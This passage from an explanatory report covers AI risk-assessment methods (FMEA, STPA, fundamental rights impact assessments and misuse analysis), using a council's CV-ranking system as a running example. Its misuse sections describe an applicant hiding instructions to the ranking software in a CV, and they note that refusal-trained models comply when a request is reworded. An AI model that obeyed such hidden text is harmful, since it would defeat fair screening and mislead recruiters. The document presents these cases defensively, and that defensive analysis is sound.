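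The 2023 study applied both methods to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. To gather background, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then carried out three FMEAs and three STPAs, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
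|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but the totals are a poor way to compare the methods, because the lists were illustrative and an unsafe control action is a different kind of thing from a failure mode. The contents of the lists are more informative.

Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. The finished model might then serve artists from those groups badly. Of the 22 failure modes that FMEA identified for training data, 12 had clear social or ethical implications, so the method was not limited to narrow technical faults. The STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late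 for the product team to use them.

The study shows that analysts can find plausible hazards without knowing how a model works internally. It is weaker as a comparison of the methods, because the same person led all six analyses using the same background material, and ideas from one could easily have carried over to another. None of the authors had ten years of experience in safety engineering. They also could not check how many hazards they had missed, because most of the failures they were trying to predict had not happened.

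PHASE came partly out of this work. To develop it, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the infection warning system, an automated insulin system and a text-to-image tool. For the infection warning system, they found that a doctor might misread or overtrust an imperfect alert and make the wrong diagnosis. A test of the model alone could have shown acceptable accuracy and missed this risk. They also added a type of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do before the safeguards are adjusted.

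They chose these cases partly because they could work closely with the developers. A council that buys a finished product would rarely have the same access, and might have to leave much of the vendor's side of the diagram blank. It could at least use those blanks to decide what to ask the vendor.

### Fairness hazards in two real hiring processes

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, August 2026) is the study closest to the council's situation. It examines recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a university school with about 150. Its method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler technique that engineers use before a detailed design exists.

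The researchers first asked HR staff how recruitment worked, drew the process as a flowchart, and had the staff correct it. Two analysts then separately examined every step for ways it could treat people unfairly. They compared their findings, assessed each hazard, proposed changes, and discussed the results with the HR staff.

They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the university. Only 4 of the 29 involved AI, all in text that staff generated with it, such as job adverts and interview questions. The others included job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominated the discussion. At both organisations, people rather than software reviewed the applications, so AI would probably account for more of the hazards at the council. But a search limited to the software could still miss much of what makes hiring unfair.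 Many of these hazards would also be outside the vendor's control, so the council would have to look for them itself.

The HR staff considered most of the hazards realistic. At the university, however, they rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because someone already was. They also identified a hazard the analysts had missed in informal or exceptional staffing arrangements outside the official process. One of them referred to the "messy world around these processes". A flowchart of official procedure is therefore a poor guide to a workplace where people often make exceptions.

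Only three HR professionals judged the results, and all of them worked on the recruitment processes being studied. Applicants might have noticed different problems. The study also did not measure whether the proposed changes made hiring fairer.

### Would another team find the same hazards?

The two analysts in the fairness study worked separately before they met, so their results show how much a hazard list depends on who writes it.

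| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found by only one analyst | 8 | 8 |

Fewer than half of the hazards were found by both analysts. With only one analyst, the manufacturer would have found either 9 or 13 of its 15 hazards, and the university either 9 or 11 of its 14. The analysts kept all 16 hazards that only one of them had found, which suggests that the other had overlooked them rather than disagreed about what counts as a hazard.

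Two analysts can also miss hazards. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation, applied to the hazards that both analysts found, gives about 17 hazards in each organisation, two to three more than the analysts found together. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two searches were independent. Both analysts used the same method and flowchart, so they were likely to miss some of the same hazards.

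Hospitals allow a harder test of hazard analysis, because they can compare predicted failures with records of real ones. In 2009, two teams at separate hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had predicted. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. The teams' estimates of how often failures happened also bore little relation to how often staff reported them.

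There are only twenty-two incidents, and staff do not report every mistake, so the records are not a reliable measure of how often each failure happens. But they are good evidence that the missed failures were real. Both teams included people from several professions and still missed failures that their own hospitals had recorded. Shebl and her co-authors conclude that teams are likely to need sources of information beyond their own experience. For the council, these could include complaints, past shortlists and conversations with rejected applicants.

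Assessors' scores vary as much as their lists do. In the lung radiotherapy study, staff first scored 34 failure modes individually. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the scores for 17 of them differed by more than 5 points on at least one of the ten-point scales. The staff then met to agree on final scores, and removed two failure modes and added four.

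Some of this variation is justified. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two institutions that used the same kind of radiotherapy, and often linked differences in their scores to differences in how they worked. A fault that one clinic catches with a routine check may go unnoticed at another. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* therefore advises against directly comparing risk priority numbers from groups that worked independently. For the same reason, the council should not choose between two vendors by comparing their risk priority numbers.

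The obvious remedy is to have at least two people search for hazards separately before they discuss their findings. Rismani and colleagues recommend several analysts with different backgrounds. This takes time, which organisations often lack. In a six-month trial of FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff abandoned 7 of the other 11 because the participants had no time.

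### Can a language model do the analysis?

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, March 2025) introduces free software in which language models complete STPA tasks. The paper reports high accuracy in tests on real analyses by engineers and researchers.

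*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool in which a language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot omit any without a stated reason.

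However, the software can create entries only for actions in the control structure. If the model left out the council's HR manager, the software would create no entries about the manager's deadlines. Someone who knows the workplace still has to check the diagram, because deadlines and reading habits are often missing from the documents given to the model.

With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list may be thorough, but it may also be repetitive, and it takes longer to read. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can cite nonexistent safety standards or write untestable requirements, such as "the system should be safe".

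The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design, and checked whether the results covered 29 safety principles. A pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 26, while a weaker pair covered 15. The gap suggests that newer models will do better still. But the check looked for particular wording, so it measured whether the expected topics appeared, not whether the analysis was sound. In an earlier test, coverage seemed to jump to 100%, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed conditions.

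Their work also shows how hard it is to tell whether two lists agree. An early version of the tool treated hazards as different unless their labels matched exactly, so it reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same thing. When the researchers compared meanings instead of shared words, measured agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most types of entry. Human lists are also hard to compare, since one analyst may write "tired reviewers" where another writes "unfair reading order".

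For now, a team can sensibly use a language model alongside its human analysts. The model can work through the four questions quickly and may turn up something that people missed. The team should write its own list first, because people who start from a long, fluent list may stop looking for what it omits.

### What if a system has too many uses to list?

Some practitioners in the 2022 interviews doubted that FMEA or STPA could work for a system with no defined application, or with many, such as a large language model. A ranking system has one main job, but people use a general-purpose model to write letters, check contracts and plan holidays, and they keep finding new uses. Rismani and colleagues accepted that this was a problem, because the results of an analysis may not hold in a different context.

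One response is to analyse a narrower activity. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for the text-to-image tool, so they examined how someone generates and shares a particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. They could then identify who controlled harmful content through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

An organisation can also study the development work that every use of a model depends on, such as choosing training data, setting filters and passing requirements from one team to another. The 2023 case study found 22 failure modes in the preparation of training data alone. A fault at that stage can affect every later use, so finding it early is worthwhile even if nobody can list the uses.

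STPA also makes the task smaller by starting from losses. Hundreds of uses may lead to the same few losses, such as harm to a person's health, privacy or income. The team can begin with those losses and work back to the actions that could cause them.

Finally, an organisation that uses a general-purpose model often has a specific task for it, so it can limit its analysis to the hazards of that task. If the council used a chatbot to summarise applications, it could ask what happens when a summary leaves out a qualification, or when recruiters stop reading the originals. It would not need to consider the hazards of using the chatbot to plan holidays.

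These replies make the work manageable but do not fully answer the objection. An analysis of storyboards reveals little about someone who uses the same tool to produce fake evidence, so deliberate abuse needs its own analysis. The division of work also depends on deployers doing their share. A developer may reasonably leave the details of recruitment to the council, but if the council assumes the developer has covered them, nobody will examine the summaries.

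The PHASE guide advises updating the analysis as the system changes, especially if the control diagram changes. For instance, if the vendor added a chatbot that answered recruiters' questions about applicants, the team would need to add it to the diagram and apply the same four tests to its answers.

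## How are risks to fundamental rights analysed?

A vendor can use FMEA or STPA to discover that its ranking keeps people with career gaps off the shortlist, but scales designed for injuries and breakdowns are little help in judging how serious that is. *Fundamental rights* are basic rights and freedoms that the law guarantees to everyone. The EU lists them in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers privacy, equal treatment, work, education and access to a court. To analyse risks to these rights, a team considers how the system could interfere with each right on the list, whom that would affect, and whether the law could allow the interference.

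### How interference with a right differs from an injury

Someone who loses a finger in a machine knows about the injury and usually knows which machine caused it, but the woman who missed the council's shortlist knows only that she did not get an interview. She cannot compare herself with the other applicants, so she has no reason to complain, and the council could easily take the lack of complaints as a sign that the ranking is fair.

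An interference with a right can be lawful. Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit a right if the limit leaves the core of the right intact, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits. If the council checks the criminal records of people applying to work with children, it interferes with their privacy but has a good reason. The penalty for career gaps is much harder to justify. The council would have to show that gaps predict poor work, and that no fairer test, such as a practical exercise, would be enough.

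Benefits to some people do not reduce the harm to others. Suppose the ranking gives 9,900 applicants an answer a week sooner but wrongly excludes 100 because of past illness. The time saved does not make the interference with the 100 applicants' rights any smaller, but the council can count it as a reason for using the system when it considers whether that interference is proportionate.

### How serious is an interference?

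The vendor can apply the severity factors in CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft to the career-gap penalty. Suppose 1,500 of the council's 10,000 yearly applicants have a career gap, and the penalty keeps 60 qualified people in that group off a shortlist.

| Factor | The career-gap penalty |
|---|---|
| Nature of the harm | Unequal treatment, often for a reason connected with health or family |
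| Strength of the harm | One lost interview, or repeated rejection if nearby employers use the same system |
| Number of people | 60 qualified applicants a year |
| Whether anyone can remedy it | Partly: the council can invite someone to the next round, but cannot easily reopen a post it has filled |
| Children and others at greater risk | People who have been ill, carers, and 17-year-olds who missed school before applying for an apprenticeship |

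*Recital 48*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, mentions children's particular vulnerabilities. It also lists environmental protection as a right to consider when assessing the severity of harm.

A harm can be severe even if it affects few people. If the software could not read one blind applicant's application and so ranked him last for every post, the harm to him would be just as severe as if a thousand others shared it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights uses similar factors (scale, scope and irremediability) in its guidance for businesses, and advises assessors to consider impacts from the point of view of those affected.

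### The provider's analysis and the deployer's

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the vendor must analyse risks to fundamental rights as part of its risk management for the product. Under Article 27, some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA), which looks at how their own use of a system could affect people's rights. For example, if a council uses a vendor's system to rank job applications, the vendor can run thousands of sample applications through it to see whether the ranking penalises employment gaps, but only the council knows how far down the list its recruiters read.

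The consequences of a bad result also differ. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe the risks and plan what to do if they occur, but it sets no test that the system must pass. Under Article 27 alone, the council could report a serious risk and still start using the ranking, though other laws, such as those on discrimination, could prohibit this.

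The current text of Article 27, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires a FRIA from:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for almost all the high-risk uses in Annex III (the exception is critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply);
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

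The council therefore has to do one. A supermarket that bought the same system to hire cashiers would not have to, although its applicants could suffer the same harm.

The duty also depends on whether the system is classified as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, for example those that perform only a preparatory task, and the provider decides whether the exemption applies. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned that providers might read this exemption too broadly. The vendor in the example should not be able to use it, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

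### When to do a FRIA, and what happens to it

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it if something changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must then send the results, with a completed official template, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority may exempt some deployers from this duty when it has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval.

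Many deployers will already have done a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The original wording, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA where the two overlapped. Under the 2026 amendment, where a DPIA already meets one of the FRIA duties, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA.

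This should save the council from describing the same recruitment process twice, but the council still cannot submit the DPIA alone, because the shortcut covers only duties that the DPIA has already met. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes a guidance note's finding that DPIAs in practice pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. A council that copies most of its DPIA into its FRIA could therefore copy this gap too.

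The official template is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced it on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, wrote the draft with FRA's help and invited deployers to test it on their own systems. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice explains matters such as who must do a FRIA and how it relates to the provider's duties. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool. Deployers will have to use the template, and their duty to do a FRIA begins on 2 December 2027.

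### Three methods for doing the assessment

A template lists what the council should report, but the council still needs a way to work out the answers. Three methods are especially relevant.

Alessandro Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) proposes the main elements of a template for these assessments. A later guidance note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), adapts the method for researchers applying for EU funding. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. According to Rijo, each rating depends on the probability of harm, the number of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the difficulty of repairing it.

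Mantelero counts the number of people towards the likelihood of harm, whereas CEN-CENELEC counts it towards severity. A team that combined the two methods without adjusting for this difference would count the same people twice. The guidance note is not official EU guidance and, as Rijo points out, does not mention the 2026 amendment.

Mantelero's approach has led to practical tools. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, credits him with leading the group that developed its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) model. The group's network of data protection officers, DPD en xarxa, offers a 64-page form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, that combines a FRIA with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In October 2026, APDCAT released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental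 rights*).

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It emphasises the final decision on whether to use the system. The assessment must inform that decision, so an authority that has already signed the contract has started too late.

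The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the third method, HUDERIA, in November 2024 as a non-binding method. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Like the Danish Institute's method, it considers how serious a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed, but it also considers how likely the harm is. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, which would matter more for a system that moderates political debate than for a hiring tool.

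The ECNL guide is the closest fit for the council because it is written for public bodies with duties under Article 27. The council could add Mantelero's ratings, which are quick to use and easy for an outsider to check. There is little evidence yet that following any of the three helps people find more problems.

### A short FRIA for the council

Article 27 requires six items. The answers below assume 25 recruitment rounds a year, with an average of 400 applications in each.

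| Required item | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) How the deployer will use the system | The system ranks applications, recruiters read the top 100, and the HR manager approves a shortlist |
| (b) For how long, and how often | A one-year contract, with about 25 rounds |
| (c) Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, especially people with career gaps, disabled people, people with foreign degrees and apprentices under 18 |
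| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Shown separately below |
| (e) Human oversight | Recruiters also read a random sample of 20 low-ranked applications and may overrule the ranking |
| (f) What happens if the harm occurs | The HR manager suspends the ranking, recruiters reread the affected applications, and a named officer handles complaints |

For item (d), the council uses Mantelero's four factors. The ratings are illustrative.

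| Right | Possible interference | Probability | People exposed | Gravity | Difficulty of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (Article 8 of the Charter) | The system stores health details from applicants' explanations of their gaps | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | The system lowers the rank of people who were off work through disability | Medium | Medium | High | High |
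| Work (Article 15) | The same people fail to reach the shortlist for every council post | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Effective remedy (Article 47) | Rejected applicants do not know why they ranked low, so they cannot challenge it | Very high | Very high | High | Low |

The right to work protects people's freedom to look for work and choose an occupation, but it does not entitle anyone to a particular council job, so one low rank is a limited interference. The interference is more serious if someone gets the same low rank for one vacancy after another. The council could check for this by counting the people it has rejected five times without a recruiter ever reading their applications.

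The risk to an effective remedy is the most likely of the four and the easiest to reduce. The council could tell rejected applicants the main reason for their low rank and name someone who will review their case. A team that considered only privacy and discrimination might have missed this improvement. The Act separately requires the council to tell applicants that it uses the system.

The council should also ask whether it needs a ranking. If a simple check of required qualifications would cut 400 applications to 150, and recruiters had time to read those, the council would struggle to show that the ranking was necessary. If the council does need the ranking, it could wait for the vendor's test results on career gaps before using it.

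### Can rights be put on a scale?

Some human rights specialists doubt that anyone should rate risks to rights in this way. Rights are supposed to limit what organisations may do to people, and a "medium" risk of discrimination can sound like something a manager is free to accept. Rights also have no common unit. Nobody can say how much privacy equals one unfair rejection, so a total score for the council's system would mean very little. A neat label can also hide a guess, especially if the people who chose it would benefit from using the system.

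Some harms may also be unacceptable whatever their rating. ECNL (2023) published indicators for judging human rights assessments of AI, which cover the possibility that impacts are "unacceptably high and impossible to mitigate". In that case, the sensible response is not to use the system.

There are also arguments for rating risks to rights. Lawyers already compare interferences with rights when they decide whether one is proportionate. Mantelero's note traces the history of these assessments from the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe. The AI Act applies its definition of risk to rights as well as to health and safety. Before the council uses the ranking, nobody knows for certain whether it will discriminate, so the council has to express its uncertainty somehow. Ratings can also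 expose disagreement. If the HR manager chooses "low" and a disability group chooses "very high", they at least know what they need to discuss.

Most of the objections apply more strongly to totals and averages than to separate ratings in words. Mantelero's method avoids the worst problem because it rates each right separately, so a low risk to privacy cannot hide a high risk of discrimination. But its four levels are only ranks, so a team that numbered them 1 to 4 and multiplied the numbers would reintroduce the faults of the risk priority number.

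The ratings help the council decide what to fix first. They do not determine whether an interference with a right is lawful, which the council must assess separately. If the career-gap penalty breaks discrimination law, a "low" rating does not allow the council to keep it.

### How to consult the people affected

Applicants may know things about the harm that neither the vendor nor the council would think of. Article 27 does not expressly require deployers to consult them. However, *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the FRIA, notes that Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders.

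CEN-CENELEC gives more detailed advice to providers in Annex A of its quality management draft. Following the annex is optional. CEN still lists consultation of affected people among the contents of the finished standard, EN 18286. The annex recommends five steps, which the vendor could follow like this:

1. Set aside money and staff. The vendor pays for two workshops and for the participants' time.
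2. Identify who could suffer, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups. It invites people who have returned to work after illness, carers, recent migrants and a trade union.
3. Decide what the consultation is for. It wants to find harms it has missed and to learn which remaining risks the participants would regard as unacceptable.
4. Choose a suitable method and explain the system properly. It shows people how the ranking treats sample applications, in plain language and accessible formats.
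5. Carry out the consultation, record the findings, and tell participants what happened as a result.

The vendor should begin before designing the product and continue through testing. This may narrow the product's intended purpose. For instance, participants might persuade the vendor not to offer the ranking for apprenticeships, because 17-year-old applicants have so little work history that the system would rank them mostly on their schools and spelling.

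If the vendor cannot reach affected people directly, CEN-CENELEC suggests consulting independent experts, including human rights organisations. If the vendor wants to measure the system's effects on real people, it should first tell them about any significant risks and get their express consent.

Specialists differ over how much of the assessment should depend on consultation. At a FRA meeting in October 2024, Mantelero stressed the importance of expert assessment, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). His later guidance note includes a section on participation, so the difference is one of emphasis. Experts can better judge whether a penalty breaks the law, but an applicant might be the first to mention that people often hide an illness by listing the months they were ill as "freelance work". A test based on visible gaps would miss these cases.

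### What FRA found in practice

FRA examined how organisations were assessing these risks before the AI Act's requirements applied. Its researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. They studied systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in at least one of Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public.

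None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's previous study in 2020, but awareness of other rights remained low. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to work, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

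Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks. FRA cautioned that people can trust a system too much or have biases of their own, so oversight cannot be the only protection. The council's recruiters, for example, cannot correct a mistake in the ranking of an application they never open. FRA also found little evidence about which other measures work, making it harder for deployers to choose a better one.

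FRA's sample was small and chosen to cover different situations, so it cannot show how common these weaknesses are across Europe. The 38 interviews covered five fields, an average of fewer than eight each, including the experts, so "nobody in education" may mean only a handful of people. Interviewees may also consider rights at work that they didn't mention in the interview. FRA says the 18 members of the public were too few to represent the views of people affected by AI.

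The interviews also took place before the AI Office published its draft template, and several people said they were waiting for guidance. Practice may have improved since then. But the same omission appeared in three fields, and each time it involved a right central to the work. The council should therefore give its assessors the full list of Charter rights and require them to record why they ruled out any right on it.

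## How is misuse analysed?

Misuse analysis examines what happens when people use a system in ways other than intended, by mistake or on purpose. Hazard analysis and rights assessment both start from the intended use. The AI Act requires providers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a term that comes from product safety.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the standard ISO 12100, defines the term as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include carelessness, taking the "path of least resistance", and pressure to keep a machine running. The council's recruiters are under similar pressure because they have two days to get through hundreds of applications.

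The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC adds in prEN 18228 that providers should consider how all relevant types of user behave.

It is less clear whether the term covers crime. In *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a CEN and CENELEC working group separated foreseeable misuse from *abuse*. In foreseeable misuse, the user acts in good faith and does not mean to break the law. Abuse is use in bad faith, or use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated. Manufacturers mostly do not have to consider abuse, except in fields such as security. On this view, a knife maker has to consider people using a knife as a screwdriver, but not stabbings.

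The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does not require the behaviour to be lawful. A note in prEN 18228 states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, but this does not settle whether it includes illegal use, because under the 2021 guidance people can also misuse a product intentionally without meaning to break the law. Still, if people commonly use image generators to make illegal pictures, a company that sells one will struggle to argue that this use is unforeseeable.

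### Five kinds of misuse

It helps to sort misuse by its cause, because different causes need different controls.

| Kind of misuse | Example at the council | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A recruiter ranks applicants for a gardener's post against the job description for a driver | Show the job title above the ranking and ask the recruiter to confirm it |
| Over-reliance | A recruiter treats a low score as a rejection | Require recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications |
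| Use for a purpose the provider never intended | A manager ranks current staff to choose whom to dismiss | Accept only applications for an open vacancy |
| Deliberate abuse | An applicant hides instructions to the software in a CV | Score only text that a recruiter can also see |
| Unplanned interaction with other systems | The council's email software automatically rejects everyone below position 100 | Withhold the ranking from other software until a recruiter approves the shortlist |

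Training the recruiters would reduce honest errors and perhaps over-reliance, but it would not stop an applicant who wants to cheat.

People also bypass controls. ISO's draft requires designers to consider why someone might do this, for example because a safeguard slows down work or seems unsuitable. Reading 20 low-ranked applications could take a recruiter well over an hour, and it may feel pointless to someone who trusts the ranking. Some recruiters will open all 20 and close them without reading them. The council could check how long each application stayed open, but it would do better to give recruiters enough time to read them.

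The vendor's sales material also affects what counts as misuse. If the vendor told councils in its brochure that recruiters need to read only the top 100 applications, it could not later call stopping at 100 a mistake by the recruiters.

### Does Article 9 require a provider to control misuse?

Step (b) of Article 9(2) covers misuse, but step (d) requires measures only against the risks of intended use, so lawyers can read the provision in two ways.

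On the narrow reading, the provider must evaluate the risk of misuse but does not have to reduce it. The vendor could estimate how likely managers are to use the ranking for dismissals, record the result, and sell the product unchanged. This reading follows the literal wording of step (d), and its supporters can add that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

On the broad reading, the provider must also reduce the risks of misuse. *Recital 65*, on the European Commission's website, supports this reading. It describes a process in which the provider takes measures against foreseeable risks, considering both the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The provider should also use the instructions to warn deployers about circumstances, including misuse, that could lead to harm. Measures against misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific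 additional training, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. This limit would make little sense if providers had no duty to control misuse.

Article 9(5) also supports the broad reading. It refers to paragraph 2 as a whole and requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, which the vendor could hardly judge while ignoring a serious risk it had just evaluated. CEN-CENELEC takes the same view in its draft standard prEN 18228, where the criteria for acceptable risk apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

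The broad reading is more convincing, because the narrow one would require an evaluation that nobody had to act on. The courts have not had to decide between the two readings, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

The two readings differ less in practice than their wording suggests. The career-gap penalty harms applicants whether or not recruiters misuse the ranking, so the vendor must address it under either reading. Paragraph 3 also limits both readings to risks that the provider can reasonably address. For example, the vendor can make the software reject CVs that do not belong to a vacancy, but it cannot stop a manager from copying the scores into a spreadsheet. The readings differ most over new purposes and deliberate abuse, because these can create risks that do not exist in normal use.

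### A step-by-step procedure

A team can analyse each kind of misuse by answering five questions:

1. Who might misuse the system, and why?
2. What would the system give them that they lack now?
3. What steps would they have to take?
4. At which of those steps could the provider or deployer intervene?
5. What is the evidence for each answer?

The second question is about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what people can already do. Applicants exaggerated on their CVs long before AI, but the ranking system could also let them move up the list by adding text that no recruiter sees.

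For the third and fourth questions, the team can borrow a technique from software engineering. Engineers often write *use cases*, short accounts of how someone achieves a goal with a system. A *misuse case* has the same form but describes how someone could cause harm. The team adds a countermeasure and considers how the person would respond. For example, the vendor might make its software ignore hidden text. The applicant might then copy phrases from the job advert into the visible part of the CV. This could still raise the score, but a recruiter could see the copied phrases and judge them.

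*Threat modelling*, a method from computer security, is good at showing where to look for misuse. The team draws a diagram of how information moves through the system and marks each *trust boundary*, a point where information passes between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. A CV crosses one when it passes from the applicant to the council's software, and the scores cross another when someone exports them from the recruitment software. Threat modelling is less useful for over-reliance, where nobody is hostile and the information goes where it should. STPA suits over-reliance better because it examines people's decisions.

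The table applies the five questions to three people.

| Question | Recruiter who treats the score as a decision | Manager who reuses the system for dismissals | Applicant who hides instructions in a CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Meet the deadline | Choose quickly and have a reason to give the staff | Get an interview |
| What the system adds | An order that looks like an expert judgement | A score for each employee that looks objective | A way to influence the ranking without a person noticing |
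| Steps | Open the list, read the top, reject the rest | Collect staff CVs, load them as applications, dismiss those with the lowest scores | Add the text, apply, rank high, pass the recruiter's check |
| Where to intervene | The vendor shows the reasons for each score; the council allows time to read a sample | The vendor accepts only applications for a vacancy; the council bans this use and checks how managers choose people for redundancy | The vendor scores only visible text; the recruiter reads the whole application |
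| Evidence to collect | Records of which applications recruiters open | Questions to the vendor's support staff; large uploads with no vacancy | A comparison of visible and hidden text in past applications |

The last row takes the most work, and a team in a hurry is likely to fill it with guesses. ISO's draft warns designers not to presume that a risk is low because there have been few or no accidents. An entry of "no known cases" therefore doesn't justify a low risk rating. The vendor may have no record of managers using the ranking for dismissals because it has never looked.

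The team should also check whether a control would harm anyone. Some CVs contain hidden text for innocent reasons, such as labels that help blind people use the file with a screen reader. If the vendor automatically rejected every CV with hidden text, it might exclude disabled applicants, so ignoring the text is safer than treating it as proof of cheating.

### The guidance in NIST AI 800-1

Some misuse could cause far more harm than an unfair shortlist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) offers voluntary guidance on deliberate misuse that threatens public safety. It does not cover accidents, and it is mainly for developers of *foundation models*, which learn from broad data and can do many tasks.

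The institute published this second draft of the guidance in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it later that month. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, the consultation closed on 15 March 2025. The database lists no later step, so the second draft appears to be the latest version.

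The institute advises developers to write *threat profiles* before they train a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that would lead to harm, how the model could help with each task, and the harm itself. For example, a fraudster who pretends to be a bank has to find victims, write convincing messages, persuade people to pay, and move the money before the real bank notices. A model may help a lot with the messages but very little with moving the money, so a bank's checks on unusual payments might prevent more fraud than a filter on the model.

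The developer then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. The institute suggests considering how many people have the motive and the means, what other tools they could use, and how well society can defend itself. Since the new model does not yet exist, the developer looks at similar models already in use. It should record how it chose the profiles, why it thinks they cover enough, and how it will update them. Where possible, it should also compare earlier predictions with what happened, to see whether its estimates tend to be too low.

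Once the developer has a model to test, it can start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It should also use a *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards. The team needs a clear goal and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If three people fail to defeat a filter in an afternoon, that is little evidence that it would withstand a criminal group that can spend months on it.

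The institute acknowledges that these methods have limits. A model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. Developers may also lack the specialist knowledge to judge some threats, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. For the most serious threats, some developers set capability thresholds and apply stronger safeguards to models that reach them.

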